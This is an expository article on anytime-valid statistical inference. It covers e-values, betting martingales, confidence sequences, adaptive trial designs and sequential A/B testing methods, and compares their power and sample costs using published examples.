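The betting language goes back to Ville's 1939 book and to Shafer and Vovk's 2001 and 2019 books, which rebuilt probability theory around games. Besides his inequality, Ville proved that an event has probability zero exactly when some betting strategy makes the bettor infinitely rich whenever the event happens. In 2022 Johannes Ruf and colleagues extended this theorem to composite null hypotheses and found that they needed e-processes to do so.

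Robbins and his collaborators Donald Darling, David Siegmund and Tze Leung Lai wanted tests that could run forever. From the late 1960s they developed confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at all sample sizes at once, and the method of spreading a bet over many alternatives. In 2020 and 2021, Steven Howard, Ramdas and two colleagues extended this work to data that need not follow a standard family of distributions.

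Grünwald came from the study of minimum description length, which judges a model by how briefly it can describe the data. Any uniquely decodable code implies a set of probabilities, with shorter codes for more probable data. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) illustrates the link between compression and e-values with a 2005 experiment in which Boris Ryabko and Viktor Monarev compressed the output of random number generators with programs like zip. Saving k bits gives an e-value of 2ᵏ against the hypothesis that the bits are fair coin tosses, so saving ten bits gives 1,024.

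Vovk's conformal tests grew out of machine learning, and in 2021 he and Ruodu Wang published rules for converting and combining e-values. Ramesh Johari and colleagues developed always-valid p-values for website experiments. These are anytime-valid, like the p-value Skeptic got from her highest wealth.

Two groups independently defined the e-process, though neither used that name, and this is the best evidence that these lines of research belong together. Howard's group required the process to stay below a family of test martingales, while Grünwald's group required it to give an e-value at every stopping time. A 2020 paper by Ramdas and others proved the two definitions equivalent.

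### Testing the unifying claim

The survey also argues that admissible anytime-valid methods, those that no other method can improve upon, must rely on nonnegative martingales, and that these martingales represent a bettor's wealth and generalize likelihood ratios.

A test of whether measurements are symmetric around zero shows why martingales matter. An older bet multiplies wealth by exp(x − x²/2) after a measurement x. It pays 1.65 when x is 1 and 0.22 when x is −1, for an average of only 0.94 if the two are equally likely. Raising the lower payoff to 0.35 makes the bet fair, so that wealth is a martingale, and the new bet never pays less than the old one. Tests of composite null hypotheses rely on martingales less directly. The alternating-coin test uses a different martingale for each p and reports the lowest value, which is not itself a martingale. A method that takes the lowest of several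 martingales can still be inadmissible. Universal inference has this form, and Ramdas and colleagues know of cases where another method beats it.

The link between martingales and betting is almost a matter of definition, because any nonnegative martingale describes the wealth of someone making fair bets. The link is less helpful for finding a useful game, and there is at least one gap. Tudor Manole and Ramdas constructed confidence sequences for quantities such as entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a distribution is, by following the data backward in time. Their proof uses processes called reverse submartingales, and according to the survey, nobody knows how to interpret these as bets. The admissibility theorem suggests that an equally good betting method exists but does not identify it.

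The claim about likelihood ratios is true in a weak sense. For each distribution P in a composite null hypothesis, any e-value is at most the likelihood ratio q/p for some distribution Q, much as with a simple null. But Q may change with P, and it may not be a hypothesis that anyone believes. For example, nobody thinks that zip's implied probabilities describe how a random number generator works. The numeraire theorem supports a stronger version of the claim, because it compares the chosen alternative with a single p*.

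Ramdas and colleagues also acknowledge that two related approaches, Bayes factors and description-length methods, agree with their own methods only in part. Bayes factors are e-values when the null hypothesis is simple but often not when it is composite, although the standard Bayesian t-test is an exception. Under suitable conditions, the best e-value is a Bayes factor with a particular prior on the null hypothesis, which the researcher cannot choose freely. Description-length methods also differ from e-values when the null hypothesis is composite. Ramdas and colleagues conjectured that e-processes could still be interpreted as differences in code length, using different codes, and Chugg and colleagues now say that every e-value can be interpreted this way.

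### A link with clinical trials

Ramdas et al. called for a better understanding of how their methods relate to group sequential tests. Brannath and Fischer (2026) provide much of it in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*. An adaptive design lets researchers change a trial partway through, for example by enrolling more patients after an interim analysis. To keep the trial's overall false positive rate at or below alpha, researchers use the first-stage data to set A, the false positive rate allowed in the second stage. A lies between 0 and 1, and its average under the null hypothesis is at most alpha.

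In betting terms, the first e-value is A/alpha. The second is 1/A if the trial rejects the null hypothesis and 0 if it does not, so the product is either 1/alpha or 0. Conversely, a bettor with wealth M can run a second-stage test with a false positive rate of alpha × M, capped at 1. Researchers can also turn a group sequential test into an adaptive design by setting A to the probability, given the data so far, that the planned test would falsely reject.

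In Skeptic's earlier experiment, 60 heads in 100 tosses of a supposedly fair coin left her with $7.49. With an alpha of 5%, she may test the next 100 tosses at a level of 37%, which requires only 53 heads. If she keeps staking 20% instead, she needs 58 heads to reach $20. But the test at 37% leaves her with nothing if she falls even one head short, whereas with 52 heads her usual stake would leave her about $2.19 and the chance to continue. Brannath and Fischer therefore see a difference of emphasis between formally equivalent methods. Adaptive designs try to use the whole permitted error rate, while e-value methods usually give up some of it to stay flexible.

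### E-values as evidence

Chugg and colleagues compare e-values with p-values, likelihood ratios and Bayes factors on 21 criteria drawn from several schools of statistics. In one of their examples, a trial of 50 patients gives a p-value of 0.1. The researchers tell their boss only that the result is promising, and he offers to pay for 30 more patients. He then learns the p-value and cancels the extension. The p-value is still invalid, because he would have extended the trial if the first results had been different. An e-value for the first 50 patients would still be valid.

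They conclude that e-values as a class satisfy more of the criteria than any other measure that can handle composite hypotheses. Their table does not support this, because it shows Bayes factors with subjective priors fully meeting 14 criteria, e-values as a class 12 and p-values eight. However, those Bayes factors do not generally control the false positive rate. The authors, two of whom co-wrote the survey, also caution that the list is not a scorecard.

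Some of the criteria also conflict. Coherence requires that the evidence against a broad hypothesis never exceed the evidence against a narrower one contained in it. Universal inference satisfies this because enlarging the null hypothesis cannot lower the best fit in the denominator. The numeraire is more powerful for a single alternative but can violate coherence. Two researchers can therefore report different e-values from the same data, and a low one may mean only that the researcher bet badly. For example, a researcher who never bets has an e-value of 1 even if the null hypothesis is false.

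## Confidence sequences, A/B testing and the cost of anytime validity

### From tests to intervals

Skeptic can now reject a claim about a coin. To estimate how often it lands heads, statisticians usually use a confidence interval. The procedure behind a 95% confidence interval captures the true value in 95% of studies if the researcher fixes the sample size beforehand. Recomputing the interval after every observation breaks this guarantee, just as repeated testing does for a significance test.

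A 95% confidence sequence is a sequence of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. A researcher can therefore stop at any time and report the latest interval.

To build a confidence sequence, Skeptic again plays a separate game against every possible probability of heads, p, and keeps each p against which she has less than $20. Her wealth in the game against the true p is a test martingale, so by Ville's inequality it ever reaches $20 with probability at most 5%. The true p therefore stays in her set forever with probability at least 95%.

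Suppose she spreads each dollar evenly over all the alternatives from 0 to 1. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, she keeps every p from about 0.44 to 0.75, which includes a fair coin (p = 0.5). The ordinary 95% interval runs from 0.504 to 0.696 and excludes it.

The same method works for the average of a series of measurements. In 1968 Darling and Robbins used it for sub-Gaussian data, whose extreme values are no more common than those of a normal distribution with a known standard deviation σ. They spread the bet over many stakes, using a bell curve whose width depends on a constant ρ. Ramdas and colleagues give the resulting interval after t observations as

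sample mean ± σ √[ (tρ² + 1)/(t²ρ²) × log((tρ² + 1)/α²) ].

The table compares its half-width (the distance from the center to either end) with that of an ordinary interval, for σ = 1, ρ² = 0.1 and an alpha of 5%.

| Observations | Confidence sequence | Fixed-sample interval | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3038 | 0.1960 | 1.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.1035 | 0.0620 | 1.67 |
| 10,000 | 0.0359 | 0.0196 | 1.83 |

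An ordinary interval would reach the precision in the middle row with about 359 observations instead of 1,000. The researcher may choose any ρ before seeing the data, and the choice determines the sample size at which the sequence is tightest relative to an ordinary interval. A ρ² of 0.1 is close to the best value for 100 observations. A value tuned to 10,000 observations would lower the ratio at that sample size to 1.55, but the half-width at 100 observations would be 0.89. With this formula, no choice of ρ gives a ratio below about 1.55 at any sample size.

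The ratio grows with the sample size because of the logarithm in the formula. Other ways of spreading the bet slow this growth, but no confidence sequence can shrink as fast as an ordinary interval. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which also guarantees that someone who keeps checking an ordinary test will eventually reject a true null hypothesis.

### Asymptotic confidence sequences

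The formula requires the researcher to know σ or an upper limit for it. For measurements with known bounds, such as ratings from 0 to 1, there are exact confidence sequences that adapt to the variation in the data. But revenue per customer has no such bounds, and a few customers may spend hundreds of times more than the rest.

Ian Waudby-Smith and colleagues proposed asymptotic confidence sequences for such cases in 2021. In the simplest version, the researcher uses the same formula but replaces σ with the standard deviation of the data so far. As the sample grows, the difference between the result and an exact confidence sequence shrinks faster than the intervals themselves. The data only need to meet a condition slightly stronger than finite variance. These sequences are the sequential counterpart of ordinary confidence intervals, most of which rely on the central limit theorem. The guarantee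 is likewise only approximate, and it is weakest when there are few observations, so users should collect some data before first checking the results.

In practice the approximation can work well from a modest sample. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, simulated surveys in which respondents choose between profiles, such as those of political candidates, whose attributes vary randomly and have no effect on the choices. They tested one attribute after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. Ordinary tests produced a false positive in about 35% of the simulations, and asymptotic anytime-valid tests did so in fewer than 5%.

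### Where people use these methods

An A/B test shows two versions of a web page or app to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. Because the data arrive continuously, experimenters are tempted to peek at the results before the test ends. Johari and colleagues developed their always-valid p-values for Optimizely, a commercial platform that introduced them in 2015. Their method, the mixture sequential probability ratio test, spreads its bet over many possible effect sizes. Spotify's 2023 blog post *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* also lists Uber, Netflix and Amplitude among the companies that have used or extended this test. Netflix uses sequential tests to catch faults in new software releases before they reach most customers. In February 2023, a team from Adobe, with Ramdas as a co-author, described an experimentation service that uses asymptotic confidence sequences.

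Much of this work predates the survey or appeared at about the same time, so it is evidence that the methods are useful but not that the survey spread them. Later papers by practitioners tend to cite the survey as background. For example, *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) mentions it only in a list of earlier work.

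Lindon of Netflix and Kallus of Cornell study experiments in which the treatment affects when people buy as well as how much they spend. An advertising campaign may bring sales forward without increasing the total, so which campaign is better can depend on how long the company waits. Lindon and Kallus construct a confidence sequence for the extra revenue the treatment has produced so far. They prove that the error in their basic estimate of the difference between the groups is not a martingale, whatever information the researcher is assumed to have at each moment, so they construct a separate sequence for each group and combine the two. They add that when conditions change over time, such methods should be used to report honestly what is known so far rather than to stop early and declare a winner.

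Companies often track many measures in one experiment, which adds chances for false positives. A common remedy is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of rejections that are false. Wang and Ramdas adapted the standard procedure to e-values. With ten measures and a limit of 5%, a researcher may reject one null hypothesis if its e-value is at least 200, two if both e-values are at least 100, or all ten if every e-value is at least 20. This works no matter how the measures depend on one another, while the standard p-value procedure needs conditions on the dependence.

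Molitor and colleagues also estimated how much the methods could reduce the number of survey respondents needed. In their simulations, researchers planned a fixed sample with 80% power to detect a certain effect, but stopped as soon as an anytime-valid test rejected the null hypothesis. When the true effect was 25% larger than planned, they saved more than 20% of the sample on average, and when it was two to three times as large, they saved roughly 65% to 80%. These savings are relative to a fixed sample, not to a group sequential test, which can also stop early. If both reach the planned maximum sample, the anytime-valid test has less power than an ordinary test. When Molitor and colleagues reanalyzed a survey of 18,021 Europeans about asylum seekers, ordinary confidence intervals excluded zero for 24 of 27 effects and confidence sequences for 20. The effect of one reason for migrating was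 clear after about 400 respondents.

In medicine, Judith ter Schure and colleagues developed an anytime-valid version of the logrank test, which compares how soon events such as infections occur in two groups. Suppose a vaccine trial has two large groups of equal size. If the vaccine does nothing, the next infection is equally likely to be in either group. If it halves the risk, the next infection has a 2/3 probability of being in the placebo group. A bettor who starts with $1 and bets on this alternative multiplies her wealth by 4/3 after each infection in the placebo group and by 2/3 after each one in the vaccine group. After 17 infections in the placebo group and four in the vaccine group, she has about $26, which is enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

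The bettor can carry her wealth from one trial to the next. Ter Schure and Grünwald use this for meta-analyses that researchers update whenever new data arrive. The bettor's current wealth can also guide decisions to start, stop or extend individual trials.

Other applications include election audits and the detection of changes in a stream of data. In an audit, officials examine randomly drawn ballots and stop once a confidence sequence confirms the winner. To detect a change, a bettor adds a new dollar at every observation and bets it against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. If she raises an alarm when her total wealth reaches $1,000, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1,000 observations.

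### What the flexibility costs

Spotify uses group sequential tests, and its engineers compared them with always-valid methods in a simulation. Spotify sells an experimentation platform, Confidence, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but the engineers published their code. They simulated 100,000 experiments for each setting, with 500 users in each group, a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations and one-sided tests at the 5% level. The table gives the power of each method, with ranges covering different settings of the same method. The Bonferroni method divides the 5% equally among the looks at the data.

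| Method | 14 looks | 56 looks | 500 looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group sequential, correct planned size | 0.90–0.93 | 0.89–0.93 | not tested |
| Group sequential, planned for 750 per group | 0.72–0.83 | 0.71–0.82 | not tested |
| Always-valid methods | 0.67–0.72 | 0.69–0.75 | 0.71–0.77 |
| Bonferroni | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.40 |

A single test at the end would have a power of about 0.94, so a well-planned group sequential test loses very little power. The always-valid methods miss about a quarter of the effects or more, and with 14 looks even the crude Bonferroni method detects more of them. The false positive rates of the always-valid methods were only 1% to 3%, because these methods reserve part of the permitted 5% for looks that never happened.

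However, the group sequential test depends on a good forecast of the sample size. Its false positive rate rose to 7% or 8% when more users arrived than planned. (The post's text and table give different planned numbers.) A bad forecast cannot inflate the false positive rate of the always-valid methods, but it does reduce their power. One of them had a power of only 0.57 to 0.63 when the engineers tuned it for ten users instead of 500. The engineers also point out that their simulation assumed normal data, a known variance and a fixed upper limit on the sample size, and that always-valid methods are more attractive for experiments that can run indefinitely.

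In an appendix on the drawbacks of their methods, Ramdas and colleagues concede that confidence sequences tend to be 1.5 to 2 times as wide as ordinary intervals, in line with the widths above, and that at a fixed sample size the most powerful ordinary test has more power than the best e-value. But they argue that a researcher who stops as soon as she can reject needs, on average, about as many observations as an ordinary test of the same power, or fewer. They also think critics often ask the wrong question, since e-values are designed for fast growth of evidence rather than power at one sample size.

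An anytime-valid test can have less power than an ordinary test at a fixed sample size and still need fewer observations on average. Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, consider normal measurements with a standard deviation of 1 and a true mean of 0.3, where the null hypothesis is a mean of 0. After 100 observations, the ordinary one-sided test has a power of 91%, while a bettor who knows the alternative and uses the likelihood ratio has a 79% chance of having reached $20. If she may continue, she is certain to reach $20 eventually, and she needs about 70 observations on average. If she has to estimate the mean as she goes, her power at 100 observations falls to 47%, so the low average depends on a good guess about the effect.

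Power at the maximum sample size is the better measure when that maximum is firm. This is usual in clinical trials, where, according to *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026), the protocol sets a maximum and group sequential tests dominate. It is also true of a website with predictable traffic that will end its experiment after two weeks. Average time to rejection matters more when researchers can continue for as long as necessary. A meta-analysis that keeps adding trials has no final sample size to plan for, and the operators of a new website may be unable to forecast one.

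### Getting some of the power back

Koning and van Meer argue that a researcher with a fixed maximum sample size need not lose any power. They start with an ordinary test planned for N observations. After each observation, they calculate the probability, under the null hypothesis and given the data so far, that this test will end in rejection. This probability, which is also used in adaptive clinical trials, starts at 5% and ends at 0% or 100%. After N observations the result is the same as the ordinary test's, so the power is also the same, 91% in their example.

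If the first 50 of the 100 measurements average 0.3, the value is about 0.42. The researcher may stop there and test new data at that level, as in an adaptive trial, but cannot yet reject the null hypothesis. In this example the value never reaches 1 before the last observation, because one extreme measurement could still reverse the result. Ho and Thomas (2026), in *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)*, object that early decisions would have to be randomized, which decision makers may not accept.

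An older method avoids randomization and loses only a little power. In 1982 Lan and colleagues proposed rejecting as soon as this probability exceeds a chosen level, such as 0.9. The false positive rate is then at most the original test's rate divided by 0.9. Starting with a 4.5% test keeps it within 5%, and the power in the example is still at least 90%. Peeking therefore loses very little power when the sample size has a firm maximum, and most of the loss in anytime-valid testing comes from keeping the option to continue forever. Koning and van Meer's theory helps explain this. The likelihood ratio test corresponds to an ordinary test with an enormous N and a tiny alpha, so it is poorly suited to a study that must end at N = 100.

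Ho and Thomas, data scientists at Atlassian, are more concerned with experiments that fail. They cite an estimate that 70% to 90% of new features on major platforms produce no significant improvement, so stopping hopeless experiments early may save more than stopping successful ones early. Their SPRT-z, an approximate version of Wald's test, compares no effect with the smallest effect that would justify a launch, and stops when the likelihood ratio passes either of Wald's limits. In 46 Atlassian experiments, 38 ended at the lower limit and eight at the upper one. The median experiment used 45.5% fewer users than its fixed-sample plan, but ten used more, one of them 3.4 times as many. The true effects are unknown, so we can't tell from these experiments how often the decisions were wrong.

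In simulations with both error rates matched, SPRT-z needed about 12% fewer users on average than a group sequential test, 5,826 against 6,613 when there was no effect, but its longest experiments could run to 16,644 users, compared with 11,400 for the group sequential test. When both methods had the same maximum of 15,660 users, the group sequential test had a power of 91% and SPRT-z 80%. The mixture test that Optimizely popularized needed about 2.5 times as many users as SPRT-z when there was no effect, because it had no rule for ending an experiment early without detecting an effect. A confidence sequence allows such a rule, which is to stop when the interval excludes every worthwhile effect, but this only reduced the ratio to 1.8.

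SPRT-z lacks the anytime-valid guarantee because its upper limit is 16 instead of 20 and it estimates quantities that the exact theory treats as known. Ho and Thomas tested it on groups with equal averages but differently shaped distributions, and in the worst case its false positive rate was 7.6%. On the same data, the rate was 6.7% for an ordinary fixed-sample test, 5.9% for the group sequential test and 4.6% for the mixture test. Stricter limits lowered SPRT-z's rate to 3.7%, but its power to detect a 10% improvement in that case was then only 68%, compared with 88% for a fixed-sample test that used the maximum sample.
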